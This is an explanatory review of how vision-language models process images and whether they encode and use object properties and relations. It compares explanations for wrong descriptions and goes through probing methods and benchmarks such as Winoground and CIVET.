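# Whether vision-language models represent the facts about the objects they detect

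## Objects, properties and relations inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, to read documents and, increasingly, to help run automated driving systems. A VLM can name the objects in an image correctly and still misstate their colour, number, orientation or relations to one another. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when asked the colour of a red traffic light in an image.

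The wrong word alone is not enough to tell what caused it. The colour may never have entered the model's internal states, or it may have entered them without affecting the answer. Stored knowledge of how such objects usually look may have overridden the colour in the image. The test may also be misleading, and the model may be better or worse than its score. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a VLM processes an image, and a clear idea of what it would mean for the model to represent a fact about an object as well as the object itself.

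### From the image to the next word

As *LRCP* (2026) notes, most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model in series. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that is the simplest example of this design. Many later experiments use LLaVA's descendants.

The image encoder divides the picture into square patches and produces a feature vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. One widely used encoder, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) pairs with a LLaMA language model, takes images 336 pixels on a side and uses patches 14 pixels on a side, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder's layers pass information between patches so, as *ConvCue* (2026) notes, a vector that corresponds to one location may also carry context from the rest of the picture. Information about a lamp's redness could therefore be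 stored partly in the vectors for the patches around the lamp.

The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix W, so that H = WZ, where Z stands for the image features and H for the result. Later models mostly use a small neural network, and some also merge neighbouring vectors. In the small VLMs, each under 4 billion parameters, that Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, examined, the projector usually puts out a quarter as many vectors as it takes in. A distant traffic light may cover only a patch or two, so merging is one place where its colour could plausibly get lost. One of those models, Qwen3-VL, has four projectors, which feed in features from four different depths of the encoder, and this may help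 to keep fine detail. The vectors that come out of the projector are the visual tokens. (Usage varies: *ConvCue* reserves the term for the vectors before projection.)

The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. Every position, visual or textual, goes through the same stack of layers, as *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In each layer, an attention step adds information from the current and earlier positions to each position's vector. A small network then transforms each vector separately and adds the result to that vector.

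Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, and the image usually comes before the question. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the vectors at the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. They are the same whether the user asks for the colour of the traffic light or the number of cars, so the model has to pick out the light's colour at later positions, among the words of the question. Consistent with this, Theodoridis and colleagues cite a finding by Kaduri and colleagues that the last position in the sequence attends mainly to text, which suggests that visual information reaches it through the question's words.

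That last position determines what the model writes. The language model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix with one row for every entry in the vocabulary, which yields a score for each possible next word, and then converts the scores into probabilities. It adds the chosen word to the sequence and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(word 1 | image, question) × p(word 2 | image, question, word 1) × …

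If the model always outputs the highest-scoring word, it outputs "green" whenever that word scores higher than "red" and every other candidate. The lamp affects the output only through the information that the layers have carried forward to the position where the model predicts the word.

Much of the early evidence about objects and properties comes from a different kind of model, the dual encoder, of which CLIP and ALIGN are the standard examples. A dual encoder scores how well a caption matches an image and does not generate text. One network turns the whole image into a single vector, another turns the caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two. To put the traffic-light question to CLIP, an experimenter compares the scores of "a red traffic light" and "a green traffic light" and takes the higher-scoring caption as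 the answer. Any information about the scene that affects the score must be in the single image vector.

The dual encoders CLIP and ALIGN, trained on large collections of images with captions, became standard visual components of later VLMs, according to *MS-Resampler* (2026). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA produces both a vector for the whole image and vectors for the patches, and that LLaVA builds its visual tokens from the patch vectors. Of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues studied, only InternVL3.5 has a whole-image vector in its encoder, and it discards that vector before the projector. So when a dual encoder cannot tell two captions apart, a VLM with the same image encoder may still have the missing information, since the patch vectors can hold what the whole-image vector lost. The dual encoder's failure may also come from how it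 encodes the captions.

### Why a list of contents is not a set of facts

Computer vision usually defines "detection" strictly. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes the rules of the PASCAL VOC challenge, which required a system to name an object and draw a box around it. The box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. For a VLM that only writes text, it is more useful to define detection weakly, as registering that an object of some kind is present. Neither definition requires information about an object's colour, so a system could draw a perfect box around every traffic light in a city and have no information about which of them are red.

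A property is a feature that one object has, e.g., being red, round, wooden or turned to the left. A relation holds between objects, e.g., one being left of, on, behind or taller than another. Here, a fact is that a particular object has a property or that particular objects stand in a relation. In the traffic-light case, the question already names the object, so the answer "green" is not even good evidence that the model detected the light, and an experimenter has to check that separately.

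When an image contains several objects, the model must also tie each property to the right object and each role in a relation to the right participant. This is called binding. For example, an image might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, one of them red, one green and one blue. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the shapes with the colours, and a list of the shapes and colours would be the same for all six.

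| Circle | Square | Triangle | Colours right, if the first row is the true image |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | green | blue | 3 |
| red | blue | green | 1 |
| blue | green | red | 1 |
| green | red | blue | 1 |
| green | blue | red | 0 |
| blue | red | green | 0 |

A system that has only the list of three shapes and three colours, and guesses how they pair up, would describe the whole image correctly one time in six. It would give the right colour for any one shape one time in three, and get at least one colour right four times in six. Scoring each object separately can therefore make a system that has only the list appear to know some of the facts. As objects are added, the chance of guessing the whole image falls much faster than the chance of guessing one shape's colour, because four shapes and four colours allow 24 pairings and five of each allow 120. If the three shapes stand in a row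 and position also matters, six possible orders and six pairings give 36 different scenes with the same list.

Relations raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. "The cat is left of the dog" and "the dog is left of the cat" contain the same two animals and the same relation but describe different scenes. Veikherman and colleagues exclude relational questions from their method because evidence for a cat and evidence for a dog do not add up to evidence that one is left of the other. Counting raises a different difficulty. To count the cars in an image, a model has to separate them from one another and avoid counting any of them twice.

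An image of one object on a blank background poses no binding problem. If the only object is a traffic light and the only colour is red, a list of objects and colours is enough to establish that the light is red. Ordinary photographs usually contain more. The images in Visual Attributes in the Wild, the collection from which Veikherman and colleagues drew their questions, contain more than 17 objects each on average. A street scene may include a red traffic light, a green tree and a green van, and a model could correctly detect both red and green but attach the wrong colour to the light.

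Philosophers of perception drew a similar distinction long before VLMs existed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* calls the two kinds of seeing "simple seeing" and "seeing that". A person daydreaming as he walks down a street sees the bus stop, since he does not walk into it, but he may not see that it is blue. Fred Dretske named the two kinds "non-epistemic" and "epistemic" seeing in 1969. His later *What We See* separates objects, properties (including relations) and facts, which we come to know by seeing objects and properties. We can see an object without seeing its colour, shape or orientation, as when a blue circle is at the far edge of vision. Dretske's *The Epistemology of Pain* adds the case of someone who sees an armadillo without knowing what an armadillo is.

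The parallel with VLMs is imperfect. Dretske writes about conscious experience, but one can study what information a VLM's internal states hold without taking a view on whether it has experiences. He also draws the line between things and facts in a slightly different place, because he counts registering that a traffic light is present as grasping a fact about it. His warning about inference still applies. Dretske considers it a fallacy to argue that, because someone failed to notice a difference between two scenes, he failed to see the object or property that made them different. Likewise, the answer "green" is not enough to show that a model had no information that the light was red.

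### Three things that "represents the fact" can mean

Researchers who write that a VLM represents the fact that the light is red may mean that the information is in the image features, that it is decodable, or that the model uses it.

The claim about features is the weakest. It requires only that images with a red lamp produce systematically different features from otherwise identical images with a green one. The stronger claims depend on this difference, because if two images produced the same features, every later state of the model would also be the same for the same question, including the probability of each word. The language model could then only guess the colour or rely on which colour is usual. But the requirement is easy to meet. An image file also contains the lamp's colour in this sense, and so would a set of features in which the difference was tiny and scattered over thousands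 of numbers.

Calling a fact decodable makes the further claim that a separately trained model can recover it from the VLM's internal states. This model is usually a probe, a small classifier that takes an internal vector as input and outputs a label. To build one, the experimenter runs the VLM on many images with known labels, records the vectors at some layer, trains the classifier on them and tests it on images it was not trained on. The VLM itself stays unchanged. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes only z = Wf + b, where f is the recorded vector, W and b are learned by the probe, and z gives a score for each label. Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear probes on driving-simulator scenes that differed in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian walks on the left or right side of the road.

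When a probe succeeds, that is evidence that the information is there in an accessible form, but a probe can also rely on accidental cues in the data, so experimenters need controls. Failure is harder to interpret. To keep the data manageable, Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged the vectors of all the patches, which discards the layout of the image. A probe on that average may fail to detect which side the pedestrian is on even if the full grid of patches would make it obvious. For spatial questions, they therefore also averaged the left and right halves separately and joined the two results. They state that "not encoded" means not linearly encoded, rather than completely absent.

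The logit lens is a second way of reading internal states, and in its basic form it needs no training. The experimenter multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the model's own output matrix, which ranks the whole vocabulary as if the model had to choose a word at that point. When Veikherman and colleagues did this for visual tokens on a plate in one photograph, the top words were uninformative in the early layers and included "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name appeared in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. These are single examples, but they show that an object and its properties can become readable at different depths. The lens can miss a colour that a linear probe might still find, because the vector may hold the colour in a form that the output matrix does not turn into a colour word.

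A fact is used when its presence in the internal states has a causal effect on the answer. Neither a probe nor the logit lens can establish this, because both only read those states. In principle, a probe could recover "red" from the visual tokens of every image on which the model writes "green". To test whether a fact is used, an experimenter has to change the internal states and see whether the answer changes. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that only one linear step remains between the last layer and the choice of a word, so anything still encoded non-linearly at that point cannot influence the output. Even there, a linear probe may read the colour from a part of the vector that barely affects the scores of "red" and "green".

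## Four explanations of a wrong description

A VLM may answer "green" when the traffic light is red because it doesn't represent the light's color, because it represents the color but doesn't use it, because it relies on stored knowledge instead of the image, or because the test is misleading. The evidence for these explanations often comes from different models and different kinds of fact, so all four can be right about the cases studied even if they conflict as claims about VLMs in general.

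### The fact is missing

The best-known argument for this explanation is that training rarely requires models to encode how things are arranged. Dual encoders such as CLIP are trained to give each image in a batch its highest score with its own caption. If one image shows a horse eating grass and the other captions describe kitchens, buses and beaches, a model can pick the right caption by registering only "horse" and "grass". It would also accept "the grass is eating the horse", but that caption almost never turns up. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found that several models still performed well at matching images to captions when the words were shuffled or the images were cut up and rearranged. They call ignoring arrangement a "valid shortcut strategy" and conclude that models have "little incentive" to encode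 it. They also report that adding very similar images and captions with reordered words to the training batches helped, as it should if they are right.

The argument shows only that a model can do without information about arrangement. Networks may still learn information that their training does not require.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) extends the explanation to VLMs that write answers. It looks for pairs of images to which CLIP gives almost the same vector (a cosine above 0.95), while DINOv2, an image model trained without text, gives them clearly different ones (a cosine below 0.6). CLIP has probably encoded at least one image in each pair poorly, and a language model that depends on CLIP cannot restore what CLIP left out. This inference is uncertain, because vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and the missing fact could lie in that difference. Also, LLaVA uses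 CLIP's patch vectors instead of these whole-image vectors.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, trace errors to interference between objects instead. They argue that using one shared set of features for colours and shapes helps a system to generalise, but the features can get mixed up when the system processes many objects at once. An image of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle contains all the features of a yellow X, so a model may report one. People make similar mistakes when they have to answer too quickly to attend to objects one by one. On this account, errors should depend on how many features the objects share as well as on how many objects there are, and the wrong answer should often be a property of something else in the image.

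This is more favourable to the model than the bag-of-words argument. Campbell and colleagues even treat binding errors as a sign that the model has learned colours and shapes as separate, reusable features. But they worked from the models' outputs, so they could not tell whether the mixing happens in the image encoder or later.

In a dual encoder, the fact may also be missing from the caption's vector. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) considers idealised text encoders that combine fixed vectors for the parts of a caption without regard to order. If such an encoder simply adds up word vectors, "red circle, blue square" becomes

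t(red) + t(circle) + t(blue) + t(square),

and "blue circle, red square" becomes the same sum. No image vector, however detailed, could then score the two captions differently. An encoder that added t(red circle) to t(blue square) would keep them apart, so the trouble comes from the choice of units and not from the adding. Real text encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, which means that the proof does not apply to them directly.

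### The fact is present but unused

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) attributes wrong descriptions to the way developers assemble VLMs. Developers often train the image encoder and the language model separately before training them together, so the language model can learn what visual tokens mean only in the joint stage. If the joint training data rarely include some distinction, the encoder may supply it in a form that the language model has not learned to interpret.

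Chandhok and colleagues' main example is dog breeds. Only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's joint training data (0.17%) concern breeds. Probes could tell breeds apart from the output of the encoder and of the projector, and earlier work had found that language models are good at such fine distinctions in text, yet the VLMs named breeds badly. Chandhok and colleagues infer that the encoder and the language model were each adequate for the task but the connection between them was weak. They reject the diagnosis of *Eyes Wide Shut?* for recognising and counting objects but accept it for spatial relations, on which their probes of the encoder also did poorly. Accepting it may be premature, because they averaged the patch vectors before probing them, which can hide spatial information.

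Veikherman and colleagues also defend this explanation, and estimate that it covers most of the errors that two VLMs made about colour, material and shape. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that altering the part of the image that a question is about left the answer unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, even when a probe on the image encoder could detect the alteration. This is suggestive, but detecting that a region has changed is easier than representing the fact in question. For example, a probe might detect that a traffic light has been blurred without being able to recover its colour.

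If this explanation is right, a probe should recover the true answer on the images that the model gets wrong. Errors should cluster on distinctions that are rare in the joint training data, and more joint training on those distinctions should help even if the image encoder stays fixed. Replacing the encoder with a better one should help much less.

### Stored knowledge displaces the fact

Before it receives any image, a language model has already learned from text that dogs have four legs. In an ordinary photograph this knowledge is an advantage, because the dog's legs may be hidden or blurred. It becomes a liability when the image shows an exception. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, write the balance between image and prior knowledge as a sum for yes/no questions. For a dog that an editor has given a fifth leg, the same formula reads

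log [p(five | image, question) / p(four | image, question)] = log [p(image | five, question) / p(image | four, question)] + log [p(five | question) / p(four | question)].

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, and the second is the prior. Suppose the image favours five legs by 100 to 1, but the prior favours four by 1,000 to 1. The model will then favour "four" by 10 to 1, despite having strong evidence for the right answer.

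*CounterCount* (2026) concludes that, in counting, VLMs have the visual evidence but prior knowledge outweighs it. Across 16 models, most errors on counterfactual images gave the usual number. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) likewise finds that expectations from language can cancel the benefit of visual evidence. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that if a prior is the obstacle, a few worked examples in the prompt may be enough to help. Most proposed remedies, such as new encoders or cropping and zooming, assume instead that the model cannot yet use the relevant evidence.

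The explanation predicts that wrong answers will match the prior answer and that accuracy will drop when an edit makes the prior answer false. It does little to explain the traffic light error, because red and green lights are both common and neither is a strong prior answer that could displace the true one.

Zhang and colleagues dispute the explanation for properties. They asked three VLMs questions such as whether a jacket is leather, once with the real photograph and once with a blank grey image, and measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". When the correct answer was "no", a model's lean on the blank image barely predicted its errors, while its lean on the real photograph predicted them strongly. The second result is nearly circular, because a model gets these questions wrong exactly when it leans towards "yes" on the real photograph.

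The first result is more informative but not conclusive. For colour words, a stronger average lean on the blank image went with more errors (a rank correlation of 0.42), but for materials there was no such relationship. A blank image also cannot trigger knowledge that depends on recognising the object. The photographs were ordinary ones, in which stored knowledge conflicts with the truth less often than in images edited to create such conflicts.

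### The test misleads

A test can make a model look worse than it is. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes a bias towards "yes" in many kinds of two-way question. The cause is still unclear, and earlier work mostly suggested unbalanced training data without testing the idea. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) found an extreme case with visual illusions. Models answered that the illusion held even when someone had edited the image to break it, so they were nearly perfect on intact illusions and well below chance on broken ones. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on intact illusions and 0% on broken ones, however it represented the lines or shades.

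Faulty labels have a similar effect. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the models scored badly on "steel", with a false-"yes" rate of 45.5% in one VLM. But 18 of the 20 objects that this model was marked wrong for calling steel looked metallic. Without the doubtful labels, the rate fell to 4.5%. The same check left the rates for rubber, paper and leather unchanged, so bad labels explain only some of the material errors.

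Tests can also make a model look better than it is. *DatBench* (2026) gave 27 models the text of its questions without the images and removed the questions they could still answer correctly, a problem it calls "blind solvability". *Seeing without Looking* (2026) warns that scores can hold up when experimenters weaken the visual evidence, so a good score need not imply strong perception. For dual encoders, *CompoSET* (2026) argues that much of the apparent progress on properties and relations is an artefact of how researchers built the tests. Models that had seemed competent failed when the images showed the same scene and differed by a single edit.

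Criticism of tests therefore does not always favour the models. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tests whether VLMs can estimate real-world measurements from a single image. It notes that a model may answer correctly because it knows the usual size of such an object, and that a wrong answer does not show whether the model misidentified the object or misjudged the geometry of the scene.

If the test causes the wrong description, changing the question format should change the score a great deal. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) allows this check by asking about the same edited image in yes/no, multiple-choice and open form. If a model makes the same error in all three, a bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain it.

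### One vocabulary for the labels

Several papers divide errors into two types, but they place the division at different points between the image and the answer, so their pairs of names are not interchangeable.

Veikherman and colleagues distinguish "visual-representation failures", in which the model never encoded the evidence, from "visual-utilization failures", in which it encoded the evidence but did not use it successfully. Their probe reads the visual tokens inside the language model. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish "perceptual failure" from "cognitive failure", and count an error as perceptual if the information is not linearly readable at the last layer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), which is about charts, uses "perceptual" only when the image encoder fails to represent the information. Its other category is "extraction"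 failure, in which the language model fails to parse information that may be in the visual representation.

The table applies these definitions to a wrong answer, according to how far a reader can trace the fact.

| How far the fact gets | Representation or utilisation? | Perceptual or cognitive? | Perceptual or extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | representation | perceptual | perceptual |
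| The image encoder only | representation, as the probe measures it | perceptual | extraction |
| The visual tokens in the language model, but not its last layer | utilisation | perceptual | extraction |
| The last layer | utilisation | cognitive | extraction |

The pairs agree only in the first and last rows. The middle rows matter when choosing a remedy, because a better image encoder will not help if the projector loses the fact. The simplest common convention is to call an error a representation failure if the fact is absent from every stage and a utilisation failure otherwise, and to state the last stage at which a reader could find the fact.

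*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines "visual ignorance" as representing the relevant evidence without using it to determine the answer, which is a utilisation failure. Elsewhere, the paper applies the term whenever a relevant change to the image fails to change the answer appropriately, which would include changes the model never encoded. Its probes read the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. In the cases it describes, the true count was readable there in the middle layers, but the prior answer became dominant in later layers. A probe on visual tokens could not have shown that the count had reached this position. These cases fit both the unused-fact and the stored-knowledge explanations.

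The terms "access failure" and "pooling failure" apply to dual encoders. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) uses them for errors about which of two objects is on the left. In an access failure, a linear probe can recover the answer from the whole-image vector, but comparing that vector with captions does not. The caption comparison is also a linear reading, but it is restricted to directions that actual captions produce, so it can never extract more than the best linear probe and may extract much less. In a pooling failure, the answer is missing from the whole-image vector but still present in the patch vectors.

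Both count as utilisation failures in the usual terminology, because the patch vectors contain the fact. Neither applies directly to a VLM that receives the patch vectors.

Pooling can also mislead the experimenter, because information present in the patch vectors can be inaccessible after pooling. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) calls this "readout-level spatial blindness". If a change affects M of N patches, the average vector moves only about M/N as far as the affected patches do. For a traffic light that covers 2 of 576 patches, the average moves about 1/288 as far, and variation elsewhere in the scene can easily obscure the change.

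*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) uses a finer classification, which separates failures of grounding (linking words to the right part of the image), failures of reasoning, failures of attribute extraction, and dominance of the language prior. The last is the stored-knowledge explanation under another name. The other three cannot be matched neatly to either half of the common vocabulary without checking whether the model had encoded the fact.

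### What each explanation predicts

The table separates the two arguments for a missing fact because they lead to different predictions about the wrong answers. It assumes that the probe can select the relevant patches and that the model has detected the object.

| Explanation | Can a probe read the fact? | Does an intervention inside the model change the answer? | Do errors match the prior answer? | Does rewording help? |
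|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: training gave no reason to encode it | No | Strengthening attention to the object does not help | Often, if the model falls back on what is usual | No |
| Missing: objects interfere | It can read the properties, but not which object has which | Isolating one object should help | No; they name another object's property | Little, while the image stays crowded |
| Present but unused | Yes, up to some stage | Yes, if it carries the fact to where the answer forms | No special tendency | Sometimes, if the new words connect better with the visual tokens |
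| Displaced by stored knowledge | Yes | Yes, if it weakens the prior or strengthens the visual evidence | Yes | A paraphrase does not; a warning that the object is unusual may |
| The test misleads | Often | It may shift a bias without adding any information | They follow the format, e.g., always "yes" | Yes, if the new format removes the bias |

The predictions about rewording are the least decisive. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a question about how many legs an animal has with an instruction to count them, models gave the prior answer almost as often. *CounterCount* reports that warning a model about unusual counts does help. For left and right in dual encoders, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions and found one that worked for only one of the ten encoders. A fact that a model represents but does not use can evidently be very hard to elicit by rewording.

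The type of wrong answer is more useful, but only when combined with a probe. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates answers that name a property of another object of the same kind in the image from answers that match none of them. Interference predicts the first type. An answer that matches the prior could come from a model whose stored knowledge overrode the evidence or from one that had no evidence and guessed sensibly. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) has this problem with oddly coloured objects. It attributes the errors to faulty binding or to interference from priors, but accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

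The missing-fact and unused-fact explanations therefore differ on whether a good reader can find the fact for images that the model gets wrong. The fact is present under both the unused-fact and stored-knowledge explanations, but questions that have no usual answer, such as which side of the road a pedestrian is on, can distinguish them. A model should do well on these questions if stored knowledge is the main obstacle, but it should still do badly if the language model has not learned to interpret what the encoder supplies.

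A single error can also have more than one cause. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the difficulty of combining objects, properties and relations consistently lowers performance but does not account for all of the errors. In the case of the five-legged dog, the model answers four because the image favours five by only 100 to 1, while the prior favours four by 1,000 to 1. Either stronger evidence from the encoder, at 10,000 to 1, or a weaker prior, at 10 to 1, would have produced the right answer.

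## How experiments separate detecting an object from representing a fact

Before asking why a VLM calls a red traffic light green, an experimenter has to confirm that the model detected the light in those same images, because detection varies with details such as size and distance. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered street scenes with a pedestrian or a traffic barrel 5 to 50 metres from the camera. Up to 20 metres, probes on the later layers of the image encoders detected almost perfectly whether the object was there. From 30 metres on, they were less accurate. At that distance, the barrel covers only 34 by 43 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. So if a model is wrong about which way a pedestrian is walking at 50 metres, it may have failed to detect the pedestrian, even if it detects every pedestrian at 5 metres.

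The check also needs images without the object, since a model biased towards "yes" would otherwise pass. Theodoridis and colleagues asked whether there was a pedestrian ahead in pairs of scenes that differed only in the pedestrian's presence, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. If the experiment tests a relation, the model has to detect both objects. If it uses an edited photograph, the model has to detect the object before and after the edit, because a blue banana may be harder to recognise than a yellow one.

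### Changing only the fact

Once experimenters have established that a model detects the objects, they look for a minimal pair, two images or two captions that differ only in the fact under test. Swapping words can produce such a pair of captions: "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree" use the same words but describe different scenes. An experimenter can also edit a photograph, but the edit may leave traces that a model or a probe picks up instead of the fact. Photographing the same two objects twice, and moving one in between, avoids this problem. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used a collection of such photographs. Rendering the scenes gives the most control. Theodoridis and colleagues made 500 images for every state of a fact at every distance, with the street, the weather and the pedestrian held constant within each set. However, rendered scenes may look unlike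 anything in the model's training data.

The best-known test with swapped captions comes from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, and its scoring is still in use. Four experts put together 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions made of the same words in a different order. The model scores all four combinations of image and caption. Call the scores of the two correct combinations a and d, and those of the wrong ones b and c:

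| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | a | c |
| Caption 2 | b | d |

The text score counts an example as correct if the model prefers the right caption for each image, so that a > b and d > c. The image score requires the right image for each caption, so that a > c and d > b. The group score requires all four. (*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses the names "text score" and "image score" the other way round, so it is safer to compare results by definition than by name.)

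If a model assigns the four scores independently and at random, a > b half of the time and d > c half of the time. These two comparisons have no score in common, so the chance of getting both right, as the text score requires, is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same reasoning gives 1/4 for the image score. For the group score, a and d must both exceed b and c, so they must be the top two of the four scores. Six different pairs could be the top two, all equally likely, so the chance is 1/6. This is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 because the text and image comparisons share scores, and when the text comparisons are right, the image comparisons are also right two times out of three.

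People recruited online reached 89.5% on the text score, 88.5% on the image score and 85.5% on the group score. CLIP reached 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%, and no model that Thrush and colleagues tested scored above 16.67% on the group score. Newer dual encoders have not done much better. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.25% for SigLIP 2-Giant.

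A model can do worse than chance because the chance levels assume random scores, and a model without the relevant fact doesn't necessarily score at random. If it scores caption 1 higher whatever the image, its text score is zero. Thrush and colleagues found a similar pattern in examples where both photographs came from the same series and looked alike. Most models had a group score of 0% on these examples because they chose the same image or the same caption every time.

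A model with a low group score can therefore still have some information about the fact. If each score is the sum of a general preference for the caption, a general preference for the image and a term for how well the two fit together, both preferences cancel out in a + d − b − c, which leaves only the fit. So in *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) count an example as correct if a + d > b + c. Under this rule, the Winoground score rose from 10.25% to 67% for the dual encoder SigLIP-B16 and from 69.75% to 91.38% for GPT-4.1.

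Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score underestimates models. They are right that the models' scores contain information that the group score misses, but the gain is smaller than it looks, since random scores succeed half of the time under the matching rule. Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), and on that scale SigLIP-B16 reaches only 34%, while GPT-4.1 goes from 64% to 83%. The matching rule also assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, and a model describing a single photograph does not have that information. Zhu and colleagues also compare 91.38% with the human 85.5%, which is not quite fair because people saw one image and one caption at a time and their figure is a group score.

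Winoground has two further weaknesses as a test of facts. Although its captions form minimal pairs, most of its images do not, because two photographs from a picture agency usually differ in much more than who is doing what to whom. Some captions, such as "it starts with Z and ends with A" for a picture of a zebra, also need a non-literal reading. People had a group score of only 41% on the examples that the experts marked as non-literal or ambiguous.

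### Taking the image away

A model can sometimes choose the right caption without seeing the image. For example, one older test pairs "The boy is playing in the park" with "The park is playing in the boy", and the first is more plausible whatever the image shows. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models with no access to the images beat the best VLMs on the tests then in use. They built a replacement, *SugarCrepe*, using a language model to write more plausible wrong captions.

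SugarCrepe did not solve the problem. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a caption-writing model and had it pick the more probable of the two captions in each SugarCrepe item without seeing the image. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for CLIP, which had the images. On the VL-CheckList test, similar models without images chose the right relation in up to 88% of cases, compared with 64% for CLIP. Part of the reason is that people wrote the correct captions and software wrote many of the wrong ones, so they differ in length and style.

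A text-only control of this kind shows which items provide no evidence that a model represents a fact, but it does not show that a model given the image ignored it. Udandarao and colleagues recommend scoring items in groups, as in Winoground. This helps because a model that ignores the image gets a text score of exactly zero. In the notation above, such a model has a = c and b = d, so the text score would require both a > b and b > a, which is impossible.

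When a VLM writes its answers, the wording of the prompt can change the result of a control that removes the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six widely used tests and found that four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. A control with such an instruction will therefore miss some of the items that the model can solve from the text, so the prompt should stay the same as in the real test. The 70% to 80% figure can also include correct guesses, because it divides one raw accuracy by another without subtracting chance. A model that scores 50% on four-choice questions with the image, and 25% by guessing without it, would count as keeping half of its accuracy.

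### A fully controlled test: CIVET

*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) avoids faulty labels and unbalanced photographs by generating every scene with a program. Each scene is a 9 × 9 grid on a plain background. For questions about properties, the grid contains one object, which has one of four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface (matte, glossy or neither). Each of the 72 possible objects appears in all 81 cells, giving 5,832 scenes. To test whether a model recognises stars, Rizzoli and colleagues average its performance over every colour, surface and position, so none of these can explain the result.

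The scenes for testing relations used yellow objects of different shapes, so colour could not help tell them apart. Placing a star and a triangle in every combination of two cells gives 81 × 80 = 6,480 scenes. Every question listed the possible answers in shuffled order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Guessing | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Molmo-O 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B | CLIP |
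|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a single object | 25 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Colour of a single object | 17 | 88 | 76 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Matte or glossy | 50 | 50 | 64 | 59 | 60 | 49 |
| Where the object is in the image | 11 | 42 | 47 | 62 | 61 | 14 |
| Which of two objects is closer to a third | 50 | 54 | 59 | 76 | 83 | 51 |
| Where one object is relative to another | 13 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 46 | 20 |
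| Which of two objects is larger, if either | 33 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 54 | 49 |

The models named shapes almost perfectly, but they were much worse at saying where a shape was or how it related to another one. Even accuracy at naming shapes could depend on position. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly in nearly every cell in the lower part of the grid, but only 83% and 90% of the time in the two top corners. It also hardly ever recognised cyan, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 2%. CLIP, which supplies its image encoder, scored 82% on cyan. The encoder had evidently kept much of the difference between cyan and the other colours, so the larger loss probably came after the encoder.

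Some of the models' errors about position come from the labels. Rizzoli and colleagues divided the grid into nine equal sections and called them "top left", "top center" and so on. When 91 people did the same task with a yellow star, their answers matched these labels only 73% of the time, mostly because they applied "center" to a narrower strip. The models still did worse than people, but their accuracy is better compared with 73% than with 100%.

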